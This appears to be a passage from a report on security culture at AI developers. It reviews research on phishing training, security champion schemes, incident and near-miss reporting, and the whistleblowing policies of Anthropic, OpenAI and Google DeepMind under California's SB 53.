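Ho, Mirian and colleagues studied 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, a large medical centre, during eight months of 2023 (*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*). The hospital divided the employees at random into five groups and sent each person one fake phishing email a month. People who clicked on the link saw an ordinary error page if they were in the control group and a training page if they were in one of the other four. The training was either a plain page or an interactive exercise, and it covered either phishing in general or the email the person had just fallen for.

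The training groups clicked less often than the control group, but only by 1.7 percentage points on average. In relative terms, training lowered the odds of clicking by 9.5 percent. The choice of email mattered far more. Fewer than 2 percent of recipients clicked on a message about their Outlook password, while almost 31 percent clicked on one about a change in vacation policy. By the eighth month, 56 percent of the staff had clicked at least once.

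The average probably understates a training page's effect on those who saw it, because only people who clicked saw one, and many in the training groups had not yet clicked. But few of those who saw the page read it. More than half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds, and staff completed only 24 percent of them.

Slightly reducing how often staff click malicious links does little against an attacker who needs only one victim. Suppose a spy emails ten researchers, each with a 10 percent chance of clicking. The chance that at least one clicks is 65 percent. If training cuts each person's chance to 8.3 percent, that figure falls only to 58 percent.

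The hospital's staff also had to take a general security course every year, and much of it dealt with this kind of deception. People took it at different times, so Ho and colleagues could compare those who had just finished it with those who were overdue. The two groups did not differ significantly in how often they clicked. Everyone was supposed to take the course, so this comparison cannot show how often people who had never taken it would have clicked.

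An earlier and longer experiment had a worse result. Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2021), in *Phishing in Organizations*, followed 14,733 employees of a large company with businesses in logistics, finance, transport and IT. The company sent each of them eight fake emails over 15 months. Half of the participants were taken to a training page if they did something dangerous, such as entering a password, and the other half were not. The half assigned to training did 2,730 dangerous things in total, 27 percent more than the 2,155 in the other half.

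A later survey suggested a reason. Of the respondents who remembered the training page, 43 percent said it had made them feel safe, and 40 percent agreed that the company was protecting them from bad emails. Some may have taken the page as proof that the company had caught a real attack. Only 151 of the 1,000 people the researchers approached gave complete answers, so this explanation remains a guess.

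Rozema and Davis (2025), in *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*, tested training given in advance. They randomly assigned 12,511 employees of an American financial technology firm to lecture videos with a quiz, to the same videos plus interactive exercises, or to a control group that was trained only afterwards. Each person then received one fake phishing email. About 10.5 percent of the trained staff clicked, compared with 9.8 percent of the control group, a difference that could easily be chance. The control group had only 462 people because regulations required nearly everyone to train on time. A rough calculation from these figures suggests that training could still have reduced clicks by up to about two percentage points, close to the reduction Ho and colleagues found in San Diego. The two results are therefore compatible, and both suggest that any benefit is small.

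The Zurich group behind the 15-month experiment later tested which part of training helps, if any. For *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), Lain, Jost and colleagues sent three fake emails over six weeks to 4,554 employees of a company in Switzerland. Some of those who entered login details on a fake website saw a training page straight away. Others received an email the next morning, copied to their manager, warning that a second failure would mean compulsory training. A control group heard nothing. The table shows how many of those who failed one test failed again.

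| Response to a failed test | People who failed at least once | Failed two tests | Failed all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 127 | 23.6% | 7.9% |
| Training page | 151 | 21.2% | 0.7% |
| Warning email | 136 | 14.0% | 1.5% |

The warning email taught nothing about phishing, yet it worked at least as well as the training page. Lain and colleagues concluded that training helps mainly by reminding people of the threat, and that its content adds little. This is plausible, but the email also contained a threat and went to the recipient's boss, so fear may explain part of the email's effect. The numbers in the last column are also very small. Ten people in the control group failed all three tests, compared with one who saw the training page and two who got the warning.

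### Is the way companies train to blame?

Some people in the industry accept these results but blame how the training is delivered. Phished agreed in *Traditional phishing training doesn't work* that fake emails and follow-up pages have no effect in their usual form, and argued for broader training. Phished sells training, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but independent researchers have made similar complaints. Julia Prümmer of Leiden University told Cybersecurity Dive that training often ignores why someone fell for an email.

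Perhaps companies need to make training compulsory. It was optional in the 15-month experiment, so Tóth, Dubniczky and colleagues (2025), in *Sustaining Cyber Awareness*, tested whether requiring it would help. They sent monthly fake emails to more than 1,300 employees of 20 European companies with the same owner. Anyone who fell for one had to complete a short course before returning to normal work. Within six months, the share of successful attacks had halved.

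That is the best result in this group of studies, but everyone in it had to train, so there was no untrained group to compare them with over the same months. The emails also varied in how many people they fooled. One that imitated a notification from the project-tracking tool Jira fooled 36 percent of recipients, and others fooled nobody. If the later emails happened to be easier to spot, the rate would have fallen even if staff had learned nothing.

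Mandatory training looks less effective in studies that included a comparison. Training was mandatory at the financial technology firm. In the six-week experiment, Lain and colleagues found no significant benefit from requiring the people who failed most often to take it. Cybersecurity Dive also describes a 2019 study of more than 5,400 health workers by researchers at Harvard and its affiliated health system. Staff who had clicked on at least five of fifteen fake emails had to take a course, and afterwards they still clicked more than their colleagues.

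The case for interactive training is somewhat better. In San Diego, people who completed an interactive exercise had 19 percent lower odds of clicking on later phishing emails than people who were given one but did not finish it. This may be because careful people are more likely to finish exercises. Ho and colleagues doubt that this explains the whole difference, because people who finished a plain training page did not click less. But an interactive exercise takes more effort, so the people who finish it may be unusually careful. A vendor with a better method could settle the matter by sending the same emails to people trained with it and to an untrained group.

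### Why people who know better still click

Cybersecurity training changes what people know and think much more than what they do. *Assessing the effect of cybersecurity training on end-users* (Prümmer, van Steen and van den Berg, 2024) combined the results of 69 studies. The average effect on knowledge, attitudes and other things that are supposed to lead to behaviour was 1.02 standard deviations, which means a typical trained person scored higher than roughly 85 percent of untrained people. The effect on behaviour itself was 0.36 standard deviations, which means a typical trained person did better than about 64 percent of untrained people.

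The uncertainty around the second figure runs from slightly below zero to 0.80, so the benefit could still be substantial. Prümmer and colleagues go further than their numbers allow when they say current training is clearly unable to change behaviour. Their evidence on behaviour is also thinner. According to Leiden Security and Global Affairs' *The way forward for cybersecurity training programs*, 48 of the studies measured knowledge, attitudes or intentions and 33 measured behaviour, and some of those 33 relied on self-reports.

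The gap has ordinary causes. People taking a quiz know to look for a trick, but they get real emails while thinking about something else. Employees who kept failing in the six-week experiment said that the training contained little they didn't already know, and that they had been busy or distracted. Sincerely believing in security doesn't guarantee careful behaviour either, because an engineer may still want to get a document open before a meeting. The effects of training also fade. In a 2020 study that Cybersecurity Dive describes, trained people were still better at spotting fraudulent emails after four months, but not after six.

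The same problem is likely to be worse with spies, because there is no suspicious web address to check. An OpenAI employee can remember the playground story and still answer the other parent's questions, since that parent has been pleasant for weeks and it would feel rude to stop.

In the 15-month experiment by Lain and colleagues, office workers who used computers all day were not significantly safer than field staff who rarely used them. This gives little reason to expect AI engineers to do better than hospital staff, since spotting a believable fake message about vacation policy does not depend on technical skill. Lain and colleagues were unsure, however, whether their results apply to software companies.

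### Choosing what to teach, and when

If most of the benefit of training comes from reminders, a developer should put them where the risk arises. In the 15-month experiment, a short warning at the top of a fake email cut dangerous actions by two thirds, from 2,994 to 998, and a longer warning that listed reasons for suspicion did not do significantly better. The real effect may be smaller, because the company put the warnings only on its fake emails and some staff may have learned to recognise a test. People also stop noticing warnings they see too often.

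An AI developer could use the same idea for other risks. A researcher who submits slides for a conference could get a short note on which methods are secret, and one who books a trip abroad could get advice on approaches by strangers. OpenAI's reminders on Slack are probably closer to what works than its training sessions, as long as the reminders are rare enough that people read them. In the six-week experiment, training the day after a mistake worked as well as training on the spot, so the advice probably doesn't need to be immediate.

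Training everyone the same way is simple, but much of the material will be irrelevant to any one person. Researchers need to know which ideas they may discuss with friends at other companies. The people who approve access to model weights need practice in questioning a plausible request from a colleague they like. Recruiters and executive assistants handle attachments from strangers all day, so telling them not to open any is useless. The experiments offer little direct evidence on training by role. In the San Diego experiment, tailoring the training page to the email made no consistent difference, but that is a much weaker kind of tailoring than training by role.

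People remember a story like the one about the diplomat and the champagne, but it can leave them watching for champagne instead of the general tactic. A rule such as "never scan anyone else's badge" is dull but makes clear what to do. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence for combining the two. It analyses 17 rounds of fake emails sent to 19,341 employees of an American university between 2016 and 2020, and compares the pages that people saw after clicking.

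With a basic page, clicking on one email raised a person's chance of clicking on the next by about 6 percentage points. The increase almost vanished when the page was built around emotions or mental shortcuts and also urged people to report suspicious messages. Pages that marked the warning signs in the email did slightly worse than pages that didn't. The university did not assign these features at random, and there were only 17 rounds, so this is only weak evidence about page design. Still, it suggests that OpenAI's playground story should end with an instruction, for example to tell the security team about any new acquaintance who keeps asking about work.

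Removing a danger is often better than teaching people to avoid it. A hardware security key is a small device that an employee uses to log in. It works only with the genuine website's address, so a thief who captures an employee's password through a copy of the login page still can't log in. Password managers offer similar protection by filling in a password only on the right site. Ho and colleagues think such tools are likely to be a better use of limited money than training, though they acknowledge that the tools can be awkward to run and use.

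These tools would also protect the people whom training helps least. Hydari and colleagues estimate that 85 to 90 percent of the apparent tendency to click again reflects lasting differences between people, such as their skills or job pressures, rather than the effect of the earlier click. Anthropic already requires employees to use a physical key to access its model weights. Staff still need some training, because a key does not stop a harmful attachment or a persuasive stranger.

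The same approach works for some of OpenAI's office rules. The company could fit a screen filter to every laptop before handing it out, and could stop giving staff clothes with its logo on, if it does so now. Restricting who can read the code would do more than either measure.

### How training goes wrong

The most common mistake is to treat finishing a course as proof of learning. At any one time about 84 percent of the San Diego staff were up to date with their annual course, and 89 percent of employees at the financial technology firm finished theirs, but their behaviour changed little or not at all.

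Click rates can mislead managers too. Rozema and Davis graded their fake emails on a scale from the US standards agency NIST, and found that 7 percent of recipients clicked on the ones that were easy to spot and 15 percent on the hard ones. A security manager with a target to meet can therefore lower the click rate by sending more obvious fakes. This would be especially misleading at an AI developer, where a serious attacker will write a convincing email.

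Repeated training and tests seem to do less harm than one might fear. The San Diego staff completed 23 percent of their first training sessions and 24 percent of later ones, so they had not grown tired of the material, though most had never been interested in it. Most of the 25 employees whom Lain and colleagues interviewed after the six-week experiment also felt positive about the tests, but they were volunteers at a company that had run such tests for years. Some had mistaken the tests for real attacks that the IT department had stopped.

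Tests that frighten or embarrass people are a more serious problem. The company in the 15-month experiment had to cancel one fake email, a supposed request from the chief executive, because it caused too much confusion. Rozema and Davis left out distressing subjects such as family emergencies. Real attackers won't avoid these subjects, but an employer has to keep working with the people it tricks. Oxford researchers cited by Cybersecurity Dive advise against scaring or shaming staff because it does not work. It also gives people a reason to hide their next mistake, when the security team may have only minutes to limit the damage. The email that copied in the manager reduced failures over six weeks, but the experiment was too short to show whether people would later hide them.

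Training about spies can also teach staff to suspect the wrong people. Several Trump administration officials have called the employment of Chinese nationals at AI companies a national security vulnerability, according to Mint. If a trainer repeats this, employees will start watching their Chinese colleagues, which is unfair and a poor way to find spies. The engineer whom prosecutors charged over a recording device at OpenAI, for instance, is Saudi. Employees with family in China may be among the first people Chinese intelligence approaches, and they are less likely to report an approach to a security team that already suspects them.

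An AI developer should teach staff to notice suspicious conduct, such as a colleague asking for files he doesn't need or hiding a second job. Cleaners and kitchen staff are insiders too, and they see the meeting rooms after everyone else has left, so the developer should train them to notice and report what looks wrong, as well as training its engineers to be wary of them.

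## Local security champions

A security champion works in the same team as the researchers, so they are often present when a researcher decides what to tell a friend at another company. The security department can send reminders but is rarely there at that moment.

### What a champion does

Suppose a developer forbids staff to reveal unpublished training methods. A researcher preparing a conference talk may not know whether one of her graphs breaks the rule, and she may not want to bother the security department with such a small question when she knows nobody there. She can ask the security champion at the next desk, who understands both the rule and the research and can tell her to take the numbers off one axis. If he is unsure, he asks the security department and passes on the answer. Colleagues also see him lock his screen and read access requests before approving them, and some will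 copy him if they respect his work.

Champions should also report problems from their teams to the security department. *What Keeps People Secure is That They Met The Security Team* (2024) is an interview study of people who run security awareness programmes, four of whom worked with champions. One said that champions passed information on to staff and brought back feedback that helped improve the programme. At an AI developer, a champion might report that his team has to request access to the model weights again whenever a long job crashes, and that approvers have therefore stopped reading the requests. The security department could then fix the access-request tool instead of telling approvers to pay more attention.

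In *Finding Security Champions in Blends of Organisational Culture*, Becker, Parkin and Sasse (2017) argue that companies look for champions who will repeat the security policy and neglect their need for people who question it. They reanalysed answers from 608 employees of a large company to a survey about what they would do in realistic dilemmas, such as being unable to send data to a client securely. They sorted the employees by their attitude to security policy and by how they solved problems. Some followed established rules and systems, some relied on themselves, some turned to colleagues, and others assumed that their own actions made little difference.

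The rule-followers came closest to the usual idea of a champion, but only 25 percent of them left an optional comment in the survey, compared with 43 percent of those who relied on themselves. The comments were often informative. One operations employee explained that teams shared logins to certain systems because individual logins might not work. A champion can remove the reason for sharing by getting the individual logins fixed, whereas just repeating the ban will annoy the team.

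Attitudes also varied between divisions. Rule-followers dominated in sales, while in operations more than half of the staff with the most active attitude to security thought their actions made little difference. A single profile of the ideal champion would therefore suit some teams badly. The study by Becker and colleagues helps a company decide whom to consider for the role, but it cannot show that champions make anyone safer, because it recorded what people said they would do in hypothetical situations and did not test a champion scheme.

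### Choosing champions and giving them what they need

The Norwegian software company Visma, which had over 11,000 employees, put at least one champion in each of its roughly 300 development teams. *Empowerment of Security Engineers through Security Chartering in Visma* (Iovan, Cruzes and Johansen, 2020) describes nine two-hour group discussions that the company held with 78 champions and developers in 2019. Two of the three authors worked for Visma, and the company mostly invited people from places where it had many champions, so the account may be somewhat flattering.

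Visma recommended that champions volunteer, but some teams had no volunteers, so their managers appointed someone. The appointees were generally less interested in security or knew less about it, and the introduction to the role could overwhelm them. Volunteers tended to start on the work without much prompting. Nguyen-Duc, Cruzes and colleagues (2023) surveyed 73 champions at Visma and interviewed 11 people for *Facilitating Security Champions in Software Projects*, and also found clear differences in motivation and tasks between volunteers and appointees. A company that has to appoint champions should therefore expect to spend more time preparing them.

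Enthusiasm isn't enough if colleagues don't listen to the champion. *Caring Not Scaring* (Menges, Hielscher and colleagues, 2023) followed a German industrial company that trained 17 apprentices for the role, and concluded that young employees were a plausible choice because they were open to learning. That choice would probably work poorly in AI research teams, where a new graduate may struggle to correct a famous scientist. Champions also learn where the rules are weak and have their colleagues' trust, both of which would be useful to a spy. The role should not bring extra access to model weights, because champions don't need it.

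The next step is to agree with the champion's manager how much time the role will take, since the manager sets the deadlines that security work competes with. Visma generally set aside 20 percent of a champion's working time. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, asks for much less in its large Security Guardians scheme. Its champions spend an average of 3.5 hours a month on general security work, plus about four hours on each security review of a product, according to AWS's *How to build a Security Guardians program to distribute security ownership*.

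Champions need training in the questions their colleagues will ask. The German company brought in outside experts for much of a three-day workshop but did not brief them on its own rules. The experts contradicted one another about password managers and described attacks that no apprentice could prevent. One recommended always using Tor, an anonymous browser that works poorly with many websites, and an apprentice came away thinking it would protect his social media account. Most of the apprentices worked in technical trades, but the workshop did not cover the security of industrial machines. AWS lists what a champion has to do in a review and then prepares training for each task. An AI developer could do the same with real cases, such as a draft paper or a request from an outside collaborator. Menges and colleagues add that champions should learn how to help people without belittling them.

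Champions also need a named contact in the security department who answers quickly, and they need to know what they may decide alone. At AWS, champions make the first check of a product's security documents, but a specialist from the central team still does the final review. A similar limit would suit an AI developer. A champion could be allowed to delay a conference talk for a day while the security department reviews it, but not to grant exceptions to the rules.

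Champions eventually change teams, leave the company or lose interest. AWS tries to keep them with specialised training, judo-style coloured belts, and a quarterly newsletter to senior leaders on each champion's work. A developer should still name a deputy in every team, so that someone already knows the security contact and the unresolved complaints when the champion goes. If the champion is leaving for a competitor, the handover should happen as soon as they give notice.

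### What a scheme costs

A hypothetical developer with 3,000 staff and one champion for every 50 people would have 60 champions. If each spent 10 percent of the week on the role, their combined time would equal that of six full-time employees. At Visma's allowance of 20 percent, it would equal that of twelve. At 3.5 hours a month, the AWS figure for general work, it would equal that of slightly more than one.

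A champion who spends a tenth of a 40-hour week on the role has four hours, or less than five minutes for each colleague. That is enough for occasional questions, but not for checking everybody's work. The scheme makes up for the working time it uses if it saves each colleague about five minutes a week, for instance by getting a slow approval tool repaired, even without counting any theft or leak it prevents.

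The six posts do not include the people who run the scheme. Training 60 champions for three days each takes 180 working days, or most of one person's year. If a quarter of the champions leave the role each year, the developer has to train 15 replacements.

A developer could instead hire six more security specialists, who would know far more about security than part-time champions. AWS chose champions partly because security specialists take longer to hire than other technical staff, and because its product teams always grew faster than its security team. Six specialists also cannot sit with 60 teams at once. But if a developer has only one person answering its champions' questions, hiring a second specialist may help more than appointing more champions.

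### The evidence that champions help

With a security champions scheme in place at AWS, security reviews found 22.5 percent fewer medium- or high-severity problems and took 26.9 percent less time. In its slides, AWS (2022) reported that the reduction came to 15,973 problems and that it had trained about 2,000 engineers.

AWS did not explain how it made the comparison. If it compared products with a champion to products without one, part of the difference may come from the teams themselves, because the company began with engineers who already cared about security. The faults were also in products that AWS was about to launch. A champion who looks at a design early could well reduce such faults, but that is little evidence about whether a champion would stop a colleague from copying research files or talking to a spy.

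Menges and colleagues interviewed 14 apprentices before the German workshop, and 16 answered a questionnaire three months later. Thirteen of the 16 now saw themselves as champions. Seven said they had switched to stronger passwords, and others said they avoided public wifi or took more care with private data. Nobody checked these answers, and there was no comparison group. The company had expected every apprentice to give colleagues a talk about what they had learned, but only one reported doing so. Champion schemes are meant to make colleagues behave more safely, but the researchers did not measure whether this happened.

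There is little other research on security champions. *Establishing a Security Champion in Agile Software Teams* (Aalvik, Nguyen-Duc and colleagues, 2023), a systematic review, found only 11 original studies and drew from them 14 steps and 32 actions for setting up a scheme. The research also comes from a small group of people, since Cruzes and Iovan co-wrote both this review and the two Visma studies. None of the schemes described here assigned champions to teams at random. A large AI developer could easily do this by introducing champions in a randomly chosen half of its teams first and comparing how many questions and problems each half brought to the security department.

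Nuclear sites have tried a related role with more authority. In 2002 the Russian state nuclear corporation Rosatom and the US Department of Energy launched a programme to improve security culture, and nine Russian sites took part in the pilot. Its key component was appointing culture coordinators with the authority to organise and carry out this work at their sites. Because each coordinator was responsible for a site rather than a single team, as a champion is, the closest equivalent at an AI developer would be the person who runs the network of champions.

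*Nuclear security culture enhancement* (Geraskin, Krasnoborodko and colleagues, 2015) credits the coordinators with keeping the pilot going and says their contribution "cannot be overstated". This is praise rather than a measurement, and it may not be independent, because one of the authors, Taisia Piskureva, had earlier co-written *Experience in Implementing a System Approach to Personnel Training on Nuclear Sites* (Piskureva and Kornelyuk, 2013), about staff training under the same Russian-American effort. The pilot also had American support, so it cannot show whether coordinators would keep up the work without that support.

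No leading AI developer appears to have described a champion scheme in public, although some may have one. OpenAI's job advertisement for a *Security Engineer, Insider Threat Detection & Response* lists "engaging a robust security culture" among its security team's principles, but that is an aim rather than a scheme. AWS is the closest case, since it hosts Anthropic's models, but its published results concern ordinary product security.

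### How schemes fail

Lack of time is the most common complaint. Seven of the 13 apprentices who saw themselves as champions said they did not have or would not get enough time for the role. At Visma, which had a formal time allowance, only some champions said they had enough. Where champions or their managers had the power to put security first, they sometimes used more than the allowance, and their teams scored higher on the company's internal security rating. Other teams left the time unused and scored lower. This is partly because Visma deducts points from teams that skip security tasks, but the unused time does show that a manager can cancel an allowance in practice by filling the week with other work.

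Champions can also become informers, or seem like informers to their colleagues. The German company's head of information security asked the apprentices to check monthly for security issues at their sites, and assured them that he would not blame employees. Menges and colleagues took this as a sign that he knew colleagues might see the champions as "snitches". The danger is greater in an insider-threat programme, because its investigators want to know who was responsible. If a researcher admits to her champion that she lent someone her badge and then gets a formal warning, her team will stop asking him questions, and he can no longer catch small mistakes early.

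A developer can reduce this risk by asking champions to report faulty rules and recurring problems without saying who was involved. A champion who sees a colleague secretly copying files still has to report it, but through the same channel as any other employee. The developer should tell the whole team about this arrangement when it appoints the champion.

Other teams treat the champion as the person who does security for them. *Care and Feeding of Your Security Champion* (Jaatun and Cruzes, 2021) describes the champion as someone the team can rely on when things get difficult, but some people in the Visma discussions believed that the champion should do all of the team's security work. A champion with four hours a week cannot do that for 50 people, and cannot read access requests for the colleagues who have to approve them. Visma decided to explain the division of work to whole teams when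 they join its programme. AWS holds the product team responsible for security even when it has a champion.

Finally, the security department may not act on what it hears. When the organisers of the Visma discussions presented the results, the central security team replied that it already knew about some of the problems but had not yet made them a priority. Many champions did not feel part of the company's security effort, and some felt that they only carried out other people's policies. The German company made a similar mistake when its apprentices set up a WhatsApp group. Managers had good reason to object, because WhatsApp collects data about who is talking to whom, but the only alternative they offered was email. An approved chat service would have met the security concern and kept the new champions talking to each other.

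## Getting staff to report incidents and concerns

A security champion can report a broken approval tool to the security department without naming anyone, but most reports involve a person. An employee may have to admit that she caused a leak, report that a colleague is copying files, or accuse executives of breaking a public promise. Each kind of report carries a different risk for her, so a developer that wants all three needs more than one hotline.

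### Four kinds of report

Suppose a researcher pastes details of a secret training method into a shared document, then notices that an outside collaborator can open it. If she reports the mistake immediately, the security team can close the document within minutes. The team needs her name to ask what she pasted and when.

A near miss is an error or weakness that could have caused harm but did not. For example, an engineer might find that his access to the model weights still works after it should have expired. If ten engineers report the same thing, the permission system has a fault, and someone can fix it without knowing who reported it.

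Concerns about a colleague are harder to handle than reports of incidents, because both the reporter and the colleague need protection. The reporter may have to keep working with the colleague, who may have an innocent explanation. Complete anonymity protects the reporter best, but it makes it harder for investigators to ask the reporter questions and lets anyone with a grudge make accusations safely.

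When an employee complains that the company is breaking its safety promises, the people she accuses may be able to fire her, so the complaint has to reach someone who does not answer to them.

| Report | Who should receive it | What the people involved need |
|---|---|---|
| Own mistake | The security response team, immediately | No punishment for an honest and prompt report |
| Near miss | A collector outside the reporter's line of management | Removal of names before managers read it |
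| Worry about a colleague | A few trained investigators with legal and personnel advice | Confidentiality for the reporter and a fair hearing for the colleague |
| Broken safety promise | Independent directors, and a regulator if they fail to act | Anonymity and legal protection against retaliation |

Staff won't always know which kind of report they have, so a single web page with two or three questions to direct them to the right place is better than four telephone numbers. But the investigators who hunt for leaks should not open the complaints about broken promises, because employees who think an investigator might see their complaint will keep quiet or go to a journalist.

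### Punishing recklessness but not mistakes

In a just culture, staff can report honest mistakes without being punished, but the organisation still punishes reckless or deliberate acts. The psychologist James Reason popularised the idea in the 1990s. He thought a blanket amnesty would be as bad as blanket punishment, because staff lose respect for a system that excuses colleagues who were plainly reckless.

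One way to decide whether to discipline someone is the substitution test, which means considering whether another person with the same training would probably have done the same thing in the same situation. If three out of four engineers would have left the same storage folder open, the company should fix its default settings. An engineer who shares a login because the approval tool takes two hours has knowingly broken a rule, but her whole team may do it, so a warning and a faster tool will achieve more than dismissal. An engineer who copies the model weights to his own laptop to work from home fails the test, because his colleagues probably wouldn't have done the same.

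The safety researcher Sidney Dekker objects that calling a mistake "honest" or "reckless" is a judgement, not a statement of fact. Employees will care most about who makes that judgement. The manager whose launch was delayed by the mistake is a poor choice. A small panel that includes someone from the employee's own profession is better, particularly if it publishes anonymous summaries of its decisions so that staff can see what it usually treats as reckless.

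If a developer doesn't punish honest mistakes, a thief can claim to have made one. Google closed its first inquiry into Linwei Ding after he signed a statement, without checking his older activity logs. A developer can promise not to punish honest mistakes and still check the logs every time. It should tell staff this in advance so that nobody sees a routine check as an accusation.

### How American aviation collects mistakes

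On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same error on the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached pilots at TWA.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, set up a reporting scheme in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which has no power over them, began collecting the reports instead. The Aviation Safety Reporting System has since received more than two million reports.

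A pilot, mechanic or air traffic controller sends a report to NASA, with a name and telephone number on a separate strip. Analysts read the report and may call with questions. They then date-stamp the strip, send it back and keep no record of the name.

The FAA is not allowed to use these reports to punish anyone. If it learns of a violation in some other way, a pilot who can produce the stamped strip avoids a fine or suspension, provided the violation was inadvertent, the pilot reported it within ten days, and the pilot has no other violation on record from the past five years. The FAA can still record the violation. The scheme does not cover crimes or accidents, and NASA passes reports of them to the authorities with the names attached.

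NASA sends urgent warnings to the FAA and others who can fix the problem, publishes a monthly newsletter of instructive cases, and keeps a public database, but it cannot order changes. Nobody can say how many crashes the reporting system has prevented, because flying became safer over the same decades for many other reasons. The system does show that professionals will report their own errors in large numbers when the recipient can't punish them and they benefit from reporting.

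An AI developer can copy most of aviation's reporting system, with some changes. Removing the name from a report protects a pilot among hundreds of thousands, but in a team of six everybody knows who was running the job that failed. Whoever collects the reports must also obscure identifying details of the work, and should probably sit outside the research department or outside the company. Aviation's ten-day reporting deadline is far too long when someone has exposed a secret, so immunity for a leak should depend on reporting it within hours of noticing it.

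The United crew's near miss also suggests that companies should share lessons with each other. AI developers can already do so through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. According to Anthropic, the Forum announced plans in 2026 to exchange information with some organisations outside its membership. For example, a report that temporary permissions still work after their expiry date could help every developer without revealing any research.

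### Why people say nothing

In 2003 the management researchers Frances Milliken, Elizabeth Morrison and Patricia Hewlin published interviews with 40 employees in industries such as consulting and finance. 85 percent of the employees recalled an important concern they had felt unable to raise with their bosses. Their reasons included fear of being punished, of looking like a troublemaker, of damaging a relationship, and that speaking up would achieve nothing. A ban on retaliation addresses only the fear of punishment.

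For ordinary incidents, staff may be deterred less by fear than by the belief that reporting achieves nothing. In a study published in 2006, Sue Evans and colleagues surveyed 186 doctors and 587 nurses in South Australia. The most common complaint about incident reporting was the lack of feedback, which about 58 percent of the doctors and 62 percent of the nurses called a barrier. Near misses were among the incidents they were least likely to report, probably because staff have to explain a patient's fall to someone but not a near fall.

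Loyalty mainly discourages staff from reporting colleagues. In a study for a US Defense Department research centre in the early 2000s, Suzanne Wood and Joanne Marshall-Mies found that people with security clearances were willing to report conduct obviously linked to espionage. They were much less willing to report a colleague's drinking or debts, although official rules required it, because they saw no connection with security and did not want to ruin a career. A developer will probably get more useful reports by asking staff to report a short list of acts, such as borrowing badges or seeking files unrelated to one's job, than by asking them to report anything unusual.

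Even a modest increase in willingness to report can greatly reduce the chance that a concern goes unreported. Suppose five colleagues each notice something wrong about an insider, and each has a 20 percent chance of reporting it. The chance that none of them does is 33 percent. If each person's chance rises to 40 percent, the chance that nobody reports falls to 8 percent. Just as a phishing attacker needs only one employee to click, the security team needs only one report. But these figures assume that the five decide independently. Colleagues may each think that someone else has reported the problem, much as the two FBI offices did before the Fort Hood shooting.

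The best evidence from computer security that staff will keep reporting comes from a 15-month phishing experiment by Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun. Employees could report suspicious messages with a button in their email program. They kept using it for the whole period, and together they detected new attacks quickly enough for the researchers to recommend the method to large organisations. Reporting a stranger's email takes no courage, so the experiment is weak evidence of whether staff would report a friend or an executive. It does support making easy reports as easy as possible and answering every one, even if only to say that the security team has fixed the fault.

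### Anthropic's policy on broken promises

In December 2025 Anthropic published rules for employees who believe the company is breaking its Responsible Scaling Policy. The rules cover only suspected breaches of that policy, and Anthropic handles other misconduct under policies it had not published, according to *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) by AIWI, an organisation that supports whistleblowers in the AI industry.

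Anthropic employees can report anonymously through a tool from NAVEX, an outside company. Board members can use it too, and apparently so can research partners and organisations that test Anthropic's models. Reports go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who was co-founder Jared Kaplan when the rules came out. Reports about the officer's own conduct go to Anthropic's president. The version of the scaling policy then in force required the officer to track and investigate reports, and to update the board regularly on substantial cases and overall trends.

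This arrangement is weak because the officer is also responsible for carrying out the scaling policy, so almost any serious breach reflects on his work, even if the report doesn't accuse him personally. The board also learns about most cases from him. The president, who can also receive reports, is more senior but is likewise an executive and founder. Under these rules, an employee who thinks the leadership as a whole has broken a promise therefore has no independent person to report to first. Sending a copy of every report straight to an independent director would be a simple remedy.

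Anthropic told staff that the law protects them from retaliation when they raise such breaches internally, but AIWI could not tell which law the company meant. AIWI was also unsure how far the rules covered contractors and partners. It welcomed Anthropic's promise to monitor and review how the system works, which no other leading developer had made publicly. It asked the company to publish how many reports it receives, how many are anonymous and how often people face retaliation for reporting.

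Reporting inside a company can be dangerous. AIWI cites two figures from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets. In 2021, 75 percent of successful whistleblowers had first reported internally, while internal reporters made up 95 percent of documented retaliation cases. The two figures don't describe quite the same population, since the first covers only successful cases. If they did, people who went to their employer first would have suffered retaliation about six times as often as those who went straight to the SEC. Part of that gap is unavoidable, because an employer can't punish a person it doesn't know about, but that is also a good argument for anonymity.

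By July 2026 Anthropic listed three channels for concerns about AI safety: an emergency alert system for harmful uses of its products, a forum where staff could suggest improvements, and the anonymous line for breaches of the scaling policy. One employee wrote online that, in practice, a worried colleague would just post in a suitable Slack channel. If so, that is a good sign, since people who trust their employer seldom need an anonymous line. The line is meant for cases where that trust has failed.

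A channel for reporting broken promises also covers only what the company has promised. Anthropic has repeatedly rewritten its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which reached version 3.4 in July. In May 2025, the company excluded its most privileged insiders from its security standard, so staff could no longer report a failure to stop those insiders as a breach. An employee who thought the change itself was dangerous needed another way to raise that concern.

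### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and California's law

OpenAI published its Raising Concerns Policy in October 2024, over a year before Anthropic published its own. It is a general whistleblowing policy, so staff do not have to work out whether a particular safety document covers their concern. OpenAI already had an anonymous "integrity hotline", which it mentioned when employees criticised the company that June, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). AIWI says OpenAI published the policy under pressure from that year's scandals.

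According to AIWI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Mistral had published at most fragments of a comparable policy by December 2025. Google's public code of conduct forbids retaliation against anyone who reports a possible violation. That is useful, but a DeepMind researcher couldn't learn from the code who would investigate a claim that the company had broken its own safety framework, or whether its directors would hear of it.

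California's SB 53, a law on the most capable AI models that took effect on 1 January 2026, provides some protection whatever a company publishes. (The law also imposes security duties and penalties.) A developer may not punish a covered employee for telling the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a superior or a colleague with power to fix the problem about certain dangers. It may not use a contract to prevent such a report either. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe one of two things:

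- the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident
- the developer has violated the law itself, for instance by making a materially false statement about such a risk.

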